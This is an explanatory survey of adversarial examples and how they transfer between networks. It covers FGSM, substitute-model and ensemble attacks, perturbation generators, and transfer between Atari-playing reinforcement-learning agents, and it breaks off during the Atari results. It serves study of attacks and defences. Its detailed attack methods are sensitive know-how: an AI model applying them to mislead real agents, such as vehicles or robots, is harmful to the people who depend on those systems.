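# Transferable adversarial examples and attacks on reinforcement-learning agents without gradient access

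## Adversarial examples, reinforcement-learning agents and what an attacker can know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make a neural network give a wrong output or one the attacker chose. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice makes an image classifier give the wrong label, often with high confidence, to a photograph it had labelled correctly. Networks that control reinforcement-learning agents have the same weakness. Such an agent learns by trial and error to play a game, steer a vehicle or move a robot. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network called the policy network chooses the agent's actions from its observations. Small changes to those observations can make a competent agent play badly, and in some experiments they have made it work toward a goal the attacker chose.

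The most direct way to compute such a change (a perturbation) uses the weights of the victim, the trained agent under attack. With the weights, an attacker can calculate the gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when each number in its input changes a little. Few attackers outside a laboratory will have those weights. But perturbations often transfer, meaning that one computed on a network the attacker owns also fools another network trained for the same task. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained a network that steers a game-playing agent toward an attacker's goal. They needed gradients through the victim's policy network, and they left open whether transfer could remove that need. An attacker might also manage without the victim's gradients by other means, such as sending the victim thousands of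 test inputs, but success by that route would not be evidence about transfer.

### Perturbations and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f and a chosen label l, they looked for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still between 0 and 1. An approximate search, guided by the network's error measure, found a barely visible change for every image they tried. In one set of unrelated photographs, the changes made the network label every image an ostrich.

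In their experiments on handwritten digits, the direction of a change to the image did the damage, and its size explained little. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of the networks they were made for to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the outcome and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced it. Many later attacks instead fix a limit on the perturbation's size, called the budget and written ε, and search for the most harmful change within it. Size is measured by a norm. The L∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

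A value of ε means very little without its norm and pixel scale, and values from different papers are often not comparable. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) attacked agents that play Atari video games from four stacked greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ budget of 0.001 lets the attacker change every number by 0.001, which is too little to see, since an ordinary 8-bit image has steps of about 0.004. The L2 length of that perturbation is 0.001 × √28,224, or 0.168, but an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.168 can either spread the change over the whole screen or concentrate it in one pixel. The paper also tested the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. The matching L1 budget is 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, one L1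 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed its shot.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to spend an L∞ budget comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It is easiest to follow on a linear function, g(x) = w·x, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are three inputs with weights 2, −1 and 3, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. To push the output up, the attacker raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the input with the negative one, each by the full 0.1. The output rises by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6, and no other change within the budget does better. In general the best perturbation is

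η = ε · sign(w),

where sign(w) replaces each weight by +1 or −1. The output then moves by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, that is εmn.

Tiny changes are dangerous because their total effect grows with the number of inputs, n, while the limit on each input stays the same. With 28,224 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the output moves by 2.8. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is about εm√n, or 0.017, which is 168 times smaller. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same pattern in their digits.

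A deep network is not linear, but close to a given input a linear function approximates it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore put the gradient in the place of the weights. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, the measure of error used in training, for a network with weights θ, input x and correct answer y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) sets

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

so each input number moves by ε in whichever direction raises the error. One backward pass through the network supplies the whole gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method is exact, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network on all ten digits the same budget gave an error rate of 89.4%. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people still read them without trouble. On a colour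 photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the explanation, as stated by Goodfellow and colleagues, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In the piecewise-linear networks it examined, the original image and its FGSM counterpart did not lie on the same linear piece, and the networks were significantly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. FGSM can still work because it needs only that the loss rise far enough along the chosen direction, which it usually does in practice.

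FGSM in this form is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack aims for a particular wrong answer, as in the ostrich example, and fails if the model gives any other. To make FGSM targeted, the attacker replaces y with the desired answer and reverses the sign, so that the perturbation lowers the error with respect to that answer.

### Agents, rewards and policies

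Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In Pong, the state is the position and motion of the ball and paddles, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is +1 for a point won and −1 for a point lost. A policy, π, maps states to actions or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Often the agent cannot access the full state and must act on an observation of it, such as a few frames of video.

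Four training algorithms recur in experiments on attacks:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy network together with an estimate of the return to expect from each state, using several learners in parallel.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves a policy network in steps, with a limit on how far each update may shift the action probabilities.
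- PPO (proximal policy optimization), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, pursues the same stability by simpler means: it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update.

An attacker using FGSM on an agent must choose which action to treat as correct, because the frames aren't labelled with the right move. Huang and colleagues used the victim's own preferred action, assuming that a well-trained agent usually chooses well, and computed the perturbation that most undermines that choice. DQN always takes the top-scoring action, which gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so they converted its scores into probabilities when computing the attack and left the victim unchanged.

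### How an observation attack enters the loop

An attack on observations changes only the input to the policy network, not the state of the environment. At each step the environment is in some state s and produces an observation, to which the attacker adds a perturbation δ. In the notation of *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy network receives s + δ and selects an action. The environment then moves on from the true state s, even though the action was chosen for a different state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalised this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which each state s has a set B(s) of permitted substitutes. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and may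 drive into a wall.

An agent's mistake affects what it observes next, because its action helps to determine the next state, whereas an image classifier's next image is unrelated to its last mistake. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker show the agent any state in place of the true one. The policy that is best without an attacker then collects no reward, while a policy that acts at random, and so ignores its observations, still collects some.

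They also proved a bound on the damage. It uses total variation distance, the greatest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of actions. The loss of expected return is at most a constant times the largest such distance between the agent's action distribution for a state and its distribution for any permitted substitute. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] multiplied by the largest possible one-step reward, which is about 19,800 times that reward when γ = 0.99, a common setting. The return is at most 100 times that reward, positive or negative, so no loss can exceed 200 times it. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. For a DQN agent, which always takes its top-scoring action, a single changed choice makes the distance 1 and the bound uninformative. The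 theorem guarantees an ordinary agent very little protection, though it does not show that attacks are easy.

Attacks on reinforcement-learning agents can differ in what they alter and when. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes attacks that perturb the agent's observations from those that change the environment's transition rule, so that the world behaves differently, and from training-time attacks, which feed a learning agent false rewards. In a test-time observation attack, the victim has finished learning and its weights stay fixed.

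*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), distinguishes attacks aimed at the agent's next decision from attacks aimed at the whole course of events. Either kind can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack may push the next action away from what the policy would have chosen, or lower the victim's return over a whole game. A targeted attack may force a specific action, or get the victim to collect an adversarial reward, which the attacker has written to replace the victim's own. Tretschk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that should carry goods from a port to a sorting centre but delivers them to the attacker's property instead. Getting the victim to pursue an adversarial reward is the most demanding of these aims because it takes a long series of actions that fit together.

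### What the attacker knows and what it controls

Attackers differ widely in what they can learn about a victim. From most access to least, the cases are roughly these:

| What the attacker has | What it can do with it |
|---|---|
| The victim's weights (white-box or gradient access) | Calculate how the victim's output changes with every number in the input |
| Queries to the victim | Feed it chosen observations and read its replies, either a score for each action or only the action taken |
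| Recordings of its behaviour | Train an imitation on past observations and the actions that followed |
| Only the training environment | Train an agent of its own on the same task |
| None of these | Work from networks, data or guesses that have no direct link to the victim |

Researchers commonly call the top row white-box and everything below it black-box, so "black-box" covers very different attackers. In Schott and colleagues' survey, a black-box attacker may probe the agent with inputs and study the outputs. Huang and colleagues' black-box attacker never queries the victim but has the training environment, and in one of their two variants also knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and all settings except the random starting weights. A result for one attacker does not carry over to the other.

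These kinds of access also don't form a strict order. An attacker who has the victim's weights can run a copy of it, and so can also query it and record what it does. But the weights don't include the environment, which an attacker with a long-term goal may well need to find out where a series of actions leads. Tretschk and colleagues list environment access and gradient access as separate assumptions.

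Besides knowledge of the victim, every observation attack requires the ability to alter the victim's inputs while it is running. Tretschk and colleagues again list this requirement separately, and suggest hacking sensors or physically changing the surroundings as ways to meet it. An attacker who has a perfect copy of the weights but no way to alter the camera feed cannot carry out the attack. Transfer doesn't remove this requirement, because at best it replaces knowledge of the victim.

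The way an attacker produces perturbations determines when it needs knowledge of the victim. One approach computes a new perturbation for each input. By Schott and colleagues' estimates, FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass per observation, stronger iterative versions take tens to hundreds, and methods that replace gradients with queries need hundreds to thousands of queries, all before the agent's next move. The alternative is to train a perturbation generator once. This is a network that takes any observation and outputs a perturbation in a single forward pass. Training it can take a lot of computation, but afterwards it runs quickly and needs no further access to the victim's weights, even if, as with the 2018 generator, its training depended on them. An attacker using a generator therefore needs the victim's gradients only during training. Without them, it would have to train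 the generator against a surrogate, a network that it owns and attacks in the victim's place.

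## Why a perturbation made for one network fools another

Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer in the same 2013 experiments that introduced the term "adversarial examples". They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B, of different sizes, on one half, and network C, with the same design as A, on the other. Then they searched for the smallest perturbations that would fool each network. Those made for A raised the error rate to 100% on A, 26.2% on B and 5.9% on C. Random noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, hardly higher than on clean digits.

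The smallest perturbations therefore transferred badly. Szegedy and colleagues then scaled them up without changing their directions, raising the standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1. The error rate from A's perturbations rose to 98% on B and 43% on C, while random noise of the same size still caused errors on fewer than 3% of digits. Across all pairings of networks trained on different halves of the data, the larger perturbations gave error rates between 22% and 50%. So an attacker's chances depended heavily on how much it could change the input and whether its surrogate was trained on the victim's training data.

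The 2013 paper did not explain the effect, but suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare points scattered densely among ordinary inputs, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected in 2014 that transfer would then be very surprising, because two separately trained networks would have to share the same scattered points. When they changed an image of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the network misclassified it over long unbroken stretches.

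### Two linear models

On their account, a perturbation doesn't have to match the victim's gradient. It only needs a positive dot product with it (multiply the matching entries and add up the results) and enough length. Two linear models with three inputs each show why. The attacker owns a surrogate with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and may change each input by ε = 0.1. The victim's weights, which the attacker cannot see, are (0.8, −1, −0.3). To raise the score, the attacker follows the signs of the surrogate's weights:

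| Input | Surrogate's weight | Change made | Victim's weight | Effect on victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.1 | 0.8 | +0.08 |
| 2 | −2 | −0.1 | −1 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

The victim's score rises by 0.15. With the victim's own gradient, the attacker would also have lowered the third input, and the score would have risen by 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.21. The surrogate's own score rises by 0.35, so an attack can be much less effective against the victim than against the surrogate.

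If a score rise of 0.12 is enough to change the victim's answer, the transferred perturbation succeeds at ε = 0.1. If it takes a rise of 0.18, the perturbation fails at ε = 0.1 but succeeds at ε = 0.12. A larger budget ε can make up for missing knowledge of the victim as long as the dot product is positive. If the dot product is negative, a larger budget moves the victim's score further in the wrong direction.

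With many inputs, even weak agreement between two models is useful. Suppose that all n of the victim's weights have the same magnitude m, and that the surrogate has the right sign for a share p of them. The victim's score then moves by

εmn(2p − 1).

In the earlier example with 28,224 inputs, the best perturbation moves the score by 2.8. A perturbation from a surrogate that gets only 55% of the signs right, slightly better than chance, moves it by 0.28, which is about 17 times the typical effect of random noise.

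*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) lists gradient alignment, the agreement between the two models' input gradients, among the conditions for transfer. Another condition is the size of the victim's input gradients, which the paper connects to the victim model's complexity. If the victim's error rises steeply as its input changes, a perturbation that is only partly in the right direction may be enough to fool it.

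Goodfellow and colleagues tried to explain why different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label. They proposed that the networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and on an RBF network, a model that responds confidently only near points it has learned. Among the examples that both the deep network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The same comparison between the deep network and the RBF network gave 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, but not all.

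### Training a substitute on the victim's answers

These early experiments gave the attacker a labelled training set. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, removed that advantage but let the attacker send queries. Their victim returns only its top label for each input. The attacker collects a small set of plausible inputs, asks the victim to label them, and trains its own network, the substitute, on the answers. It then adds new inputs where the substitute's output is changing fastest. For each input x, the new one is

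x + λ · sgn(J(x)),

where J(x) is the gradient of the substitute's score for the label the victim gave, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1. The attacker asks for labels again, retrains, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting digits become 6,400 after six rounds. At the end the attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and gives the results to the victim.

Choosing the inputs well was essential. When Papernot and colleagues queried the victim with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. With the full method and ε = 0.3, the victims made these errors:

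| Victim | What the attacker started from or spent | Perturbed inputs misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier hosted by MetaMind | 150 MNIST digits | 84.24% |
| The same classifier | 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 78.72% |
| Digit classifier hosted by Amazon | 800 queries | 96.19% |
| Digit classifier hosted by Google | 800 queries | 88.94% |
| Traffic-sign classifier trained locally | 500 or 1,000 images | 64.24% to 69.03% |

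The three companies' services trained the digit classifiers automatically on data the researchers uploaded and did not reveal the weights, so this was a proper black-box test. However, classifying digits is an easy task, and the perturbations were allowed to be large enough to be plainly visible.

Even an inaccurate substitute could produce adversarial examples that transferred. The one that began with trackpad digits got only 67% of clean MNIST digits right. Among the traffic-sign substitutes, the one with the lowest accuracy, 60%, transferred as well as or better than two with 71%. Papernot and colleagues also say that the substitute's architecture matters little, but this is harder to accept given their own figures. Nine substitutes attacking one locally trained victim at ε = 0.4 had success rates from 43% to 76%. The best was a copy of the victim's architecture, and the biggest losses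 came from removing the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image. The attack also works across quite different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) used deep networks and logistic regression as substitutes for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and some of these victims have no gradient.

To find out why the substitutes worked, Papernot and colleagues compared the signs of the substitutes' gradients with those of the victim's gradients over many images of digits. A statistical test strongly rejected independence between the signs, with scores above 61,000, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most at the central pixels, where the digits are, and agreement grew as the substitute trained. These results fit the gradient-alignment account, but the test scores do not predict how well attacks transfer,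 since the substitute with the best transfer rate had the lowest score.

A transferred attack can succeed more often than one that uses the victim's own gradient. In one experiment, researchers defended a victim network by training it on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. FGSM examples made with the victim's gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, while those made with an undefended substitute's gradient fooled it 38.54% of the time. The researchers attributed this to gradient masking, meaning that the defence had made the gradient near each training image misleading, but inputs the victim misclassified still lay nearby. When they trained the victim with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute attack's success rate fell to 1.31%. The comparison does not show that a substitute is better than full knowledge of the weights, because FGSM takes only one step and an attacker who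 has the weights can also train a substitute.

This attack combines transfer with queries to the victim. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) treats such attacks separately from those without queries. According to the paper, transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the surrogate, the victim, the data and other factors. For an attacker who cannot query the victim, it suggests making each perturbation against several surrogates at once.

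### Photographs, chosen labels and ensembles

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) moved the study of transfer from digits to ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. It tested five published networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ResNet-152, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Untargeted perturbations made with one network as the surrogate reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Targeted perturbations made the victim give the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of the images, and larger perturbations did not help.

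An untargeted perturbation only has to push the image out of the region where the victim answers correctly, while a targeted one has to push it into the region for one particular label among the 999 wrong ones. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that different networks gave to images on a plane through one photograph. The plane was spanned by the direction of VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so a single step along the gradient will usually miss the chosen label even on the surrogate. The maps also differed between networks far from the original photograph.

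Their remedy was to attack an ensemble of surrogates. If J₁ to Jₖ are the probabilities that k surrogates give to the chosen label for the altered image x*, the attacker minimises

−log(α₁J₁(x*) + … + αₖJₖ(x*)) + λ·d(x, x*).

The weights α add up to 1, d measures how far the altered image is from the original x, and λ sets how much that distance counts. In the experiments λ was zero, and the search stayed near the original without it. The idea is that an image which fools several networks at once is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Liu and colleagues left each network out in turn and attacked it with perturbations made against the other four:

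| Victim | Chosen label given: one surrogate | Chosen label given: four surrogates | Accuracy left by untargeted attack: one surrogate | Accuracy left by untargeted attack: four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–4% | 38% | 19–39% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 13–38% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–3% | 46% | 17–34% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 19–21% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 5–18% | 5% |

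Targeted attacks worked best against the ResNets, and in each of those tests the ensemble contained two other ResNets. Against GoogLeNet, whose architecture was not close to that of any surrogate, the targeted success rate was 11%. The average over the five victims therefore probably overstates how well the attack works when the attacker knows nothing about the victim's design.

Liu and colleagues also used far larger perturbations than the imperceptible ones in the earliest papers. They measured size by root mean square deviation, a typical change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The deviation was about 23 (9% of the full range) for a single surrogate, 17 for untargeted ensemble attacks and 30 for targeted ones. Perturbations below 2 fooled the surrogate but did not transfer well.

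They then submitted their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose networks, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made with four surrogates, 76% got labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% got labels that the researchers judged by eye to be close to the attacker's choice. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate, the figures were 57% and 2%. For a picture of rose hips altered to pass for a stupa, a Buddhist shrine, the service returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

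They also found that the gradients of the five networks were almost perpendicular to one another. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation from linear models, which assumes that the networks have similar weights, would not predict this. Yet the borders of the regions where the networks answered correctly lay close together. Both findings can hold because a gradient describes the slope at a single point, while a large perturbation moves the input far enough for the region's overall shape to matter more. Two nearly perpendicular directions can also agree enough to be useful, as the arithmetic for 28,224 inputs showed.

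The maps also suggest why small perturbations transfer badly. VGG-16's region of correct answers had a small hole near the photograph that the other networks' regions did not have. An attack that uses VGG-16 as a surrogate can easily end in that hole, with a perturbation that fools only VGG-16. An irregular error surface has many such holes, so perturbations made on a smoother surrogate would transfer better.

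### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how much room there is for two networks to be wrong together. They counted the perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of fixed length fools a network. Suppose that a direction works if it gives at least a fraction α of the steepest possible rise in error. In an input space of d dimensions, the largest number of perpendicular directions that meet this condition is

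k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where the brackets mean rounding down. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the fractions captured by perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, each direction uses up at least 0.04 of that total, and there is room for 25.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, an average of 44.28 such directions fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time, so the two networks shared a broad region of errors. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks of different designs. Only 2.24 of the surrogate's 15.18 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time. An L2 length of 5 is a large change, about 0.18 per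 pixel when spread evenly over 784 pixels. *PubDef* (2023) later ran a check on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It took 264 transferred perturbations for each of three images and found some evidence that they lay in a space of few dimensions, but only for surrogates trained to resist attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance to the models' boundaries, the points where a model changes its answer. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the surrogate network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64. The boundary of an undefended victim network was, on average, 0.32 from that point. After adversarial training (training on adversarial examples as a defence), the gap was 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3 would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5. For most pairs of models, the boundaries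 were also close in random directions and toward a digit of another class.

These distances explain what Szegedy and colleagues had seen four years earlier. The smallest perturbation that fools a surrogate stops at the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary may lie just beyond it. A somewhat longer perturbation in the same direction crosses both. The exception was a support vector machine surrogate, whose boundary in adversarial directions was much further from those of the other models. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to their implementation.

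### Shared features, and a case without transfer

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that separately trained networks put their boundaries in nearly the same places because of the data. Standard image collections contain patterns that predict the label very well but that people don't notice or understand, and a small change to an image can reverse them. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. Training only for accuracy encourages a network to use them, and a second network trained on similar images will tend to learn the same ones. A perturbation that reverses such a pattern therefore misleads both networks.

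*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) credits Ilyas and colleagues with showing that non-robust features can account for much of a network's accuracy on data such as CIFAR-10. It argues that these features are less alien than supposed, because they rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust features that people can recognise. The paper uses this link to make targeted perturbations that transfer to other networks.

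If transfer comes from the data, an attacker should be able to fool a network without a surrogate, and Tramèr and colleagues had already done so in 2017. They took MNIST's 3s and 7s, computed the average image of each class, and shifted every digit a fixed distance in the direction of the other class's average. A shift of L2 length 4 cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that the shift must fool a model on some inputs if the model's internal features roughly preserve the shift's direction and the model relies on the difference between the class averages. Any accurate linear or quadratic model of this task meets these conditions, but the convolutional network did not.

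Researchers also built a dataset on which transfer fails. With the original images of 3s and 7s, perturbations transferred between linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels therefore identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model learned to rely on this product, but the linear model still used the strokes because it cannot compute products. Changing the pixels' signs so that their product flipped fooled the quadratic model, and an ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear one, but neither perturbation worked on the other model. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both.

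The altered digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real data have this property. The experiment still disproves the claim that two accurate but vulnerable models must share their adversarial examples. It also supports the view that adversarial examples transfer because models rely on the same features, since transfer disappeared once the two models relied on different features.

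### Generators trained on a surrogate

All the attacks described so far compute a separate perturbation for each image or apply a fixed shift. A perturbation generator instead has to learn a rule that covers every image, and for its perturbations to transfer, that rule must not depend too closely on the surrogate used in training. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) trained a generator against a classifier with fixed weights. At each training step, the generator alters a batch of images without limit. The method clips the changes to the L∞ budget and passes the resulting images to the classifier. Backpropagation through the classifier then updates the generator's weights to increase the classifier's error.

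Two choices in this design help the perturbations transfer. The loss is "relativistic", meaning that it uses the classifier's outputs for both the clean and the altered image. The training images can come from any source, so an attacker does not need the victim's data. An attacker without access to the victim uses a surrogate as the fixed classifier.

*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) adapted the scheme to make networks output a chosen label, which was the harder case in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A generator trained only to make one classifier output that label may learn the classifier's peculiarities. The paper's method instead trains the generator to make altered images resemble a collection of real images of the target class, as represented by a fixed, pretrained network. One part of the loss matches the overall distribution of the images, and another matches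 which images are neighbours. Training used 50,000 random ImageNet photographs to alter and 1,300 unlabelled photographs for each target class. The choice of images to alter mattered little, and paintings also worked.

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), attacks trained against ImageNet classifiers transferred unevenly to classifiers for other image collections. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale. Those trained against an ensemble of four surrogates transferred significantly better than those trained against VGG-16 alone. Even so, the three ensemble versions left victims with an accuracy of 51% to 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% to 89% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CUB-200-2011, a set of bird photographs, they left an accuracy of only 18% to 35%.

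### Evaluations and theory in 2025 and 2026

Most of the high transfer rates in this literature date from before 2020, and recent work has questioned how reliable and comparable they are. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that the popular way of evaluating transferable attacks makes an assumption that a true black-box attacker could not, and proposes tests that exclude prior knowledge of the victim. The objection is partly justified for the older experiments, because all five networks in Liu and colleagues' main tests were trained on ImageNet, and Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that transfer drops sharply when the surrogate and the victim are trained on different images.

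*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that transfer attacks still had no standard benchmark despite the new methods, and it offers one with common conditions and measures. Without common conditions, a higher success rate in a newer paper may come from a larger budget or a surrogate more similar to the victim. The paper counts an attack as transfer-based only if it needs no interaction with the victim. That definition excludes Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack, which depends on the victim's labels.

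*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tests whether transfer depends on where the attacker makes the change. It compares perturbations of the input image with perturbations of a network's internal representation, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Each perturbation was optimised on some image classifiers and tested on others. Perturbations of the image worked about as well on new classifiers as on the original ones, or slightly worse. Perturbations of the representation seriously disrupted the networks they were made for but had little or no effect on new ones.

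Changes to the input probably transfer better than changes to hidden layers because every classifier receives the same pixels but develops its own internal representation during training. A direction that is meaningful inside one network may therefore mean nothing inside another. Changes to the first layer's output sometimes transferred partially, perhaps because networks have diverged less at that depth. An attack on an agent's observations changes the input, so it is the kind of perturbation that transferred.

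In the same experiments, the number of networks used to optimise a perturbation seemed to make no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains from ensembles in 2016. The 2025 attacks on images used universal perturbations, each applied to many images, whereas Liu and colleagues computed a new one for each photograph. A perturbation that has to work on many images may already have lost most of what was specific to one network, leaving less for an ensemble to add, but neither paper tested this.

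## Transfer between independently trained game-playing agents

Image classifiers built for the same task usually learn from similar photographs, which helps explain why they share weaknesses, but agents that learn the same game each produce their own training data. An agent's early moves determine which parts of the game it sees, and those moves depend on its random starting weights and its learning algorithm. Huang and colleagues, whose 2017 paper was among the first to attack trained agents with adversarial examples, therefore thought that two good agents for one game might rely on quite different features of the screen. A perturbation made for one might then have no effect on the other.

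### Four games and three training algorithms

The researchers trained agents on four Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. For each game, they trained five policies with each of three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. They kept up to three policies per pairing of game and algorithm, choosing from those that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, had only one qualifying policy, so there was no second A3C agent to act as its surrogate.

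Each result is the victim's average score over ten rollouts, or runs of the game. The transfer tests covered every combination of surrogate and victim. A game with three policies per algorithm has 18 ordered pairs of policies trained with the same algorithm and 54 trained with different ones.

Pairs trained with different algorithms represent the less informed of the paper's two black-box attackers, who does not know the victim's algorithm or its settings. Even in those pairs, the surrogates were more similar to the victims than a real attacker could count on, because all the policies had the same architecture (two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 256 units) and the same kind of input. The attacker also needed extensive access to the game, since each TRPO or A3C policy took 200 million steps of play and up to two days on a rented server.

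### Perturbing a policy that has no correct answers

Huang and colleagues had no labelled moves, so they used the policy's most probable action, a*, as the label for FGSM. Their loss was −log π(a*|s), where π(a*|s) is the policy's probability of choosing a* in state s.

TRPO and A3C policies output this probability directly. For DQN agents, the researchers computed it from the Q-values with a softmax:

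p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)).

Suppose that the Q-values for moving up, staying still and moving down are 2, 1 and 0.5. The softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The loss is −ln 0.63, or 0.46, and its derivatives with respect to the three Q-values are −0.37, 0.23 and 0.14. To raise the loss, FGSM changes the pixels to lower the Q-value for moving up and raise the other two, with more weight on staying still than on moving down.

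In a transfer attack, both the gradient and the preferred action come from the surrogate, so the attack can fail in two ways. The surrogate's gradient may point in a direction that hardly affects the victim. Or the two agents may prefer different actions in a given frame, in which case the perturbation pushes the victim away from an action it would not have taken anyway. The second problem mostly does not arise with image classifiers, because the surrogate and the victim learned to give the same labels.

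### Results with and without the victim's weights

When the attacker had full access to the victim, perturbations with an L∞ budget of only 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the other agents, especially to L∞ perturbations in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

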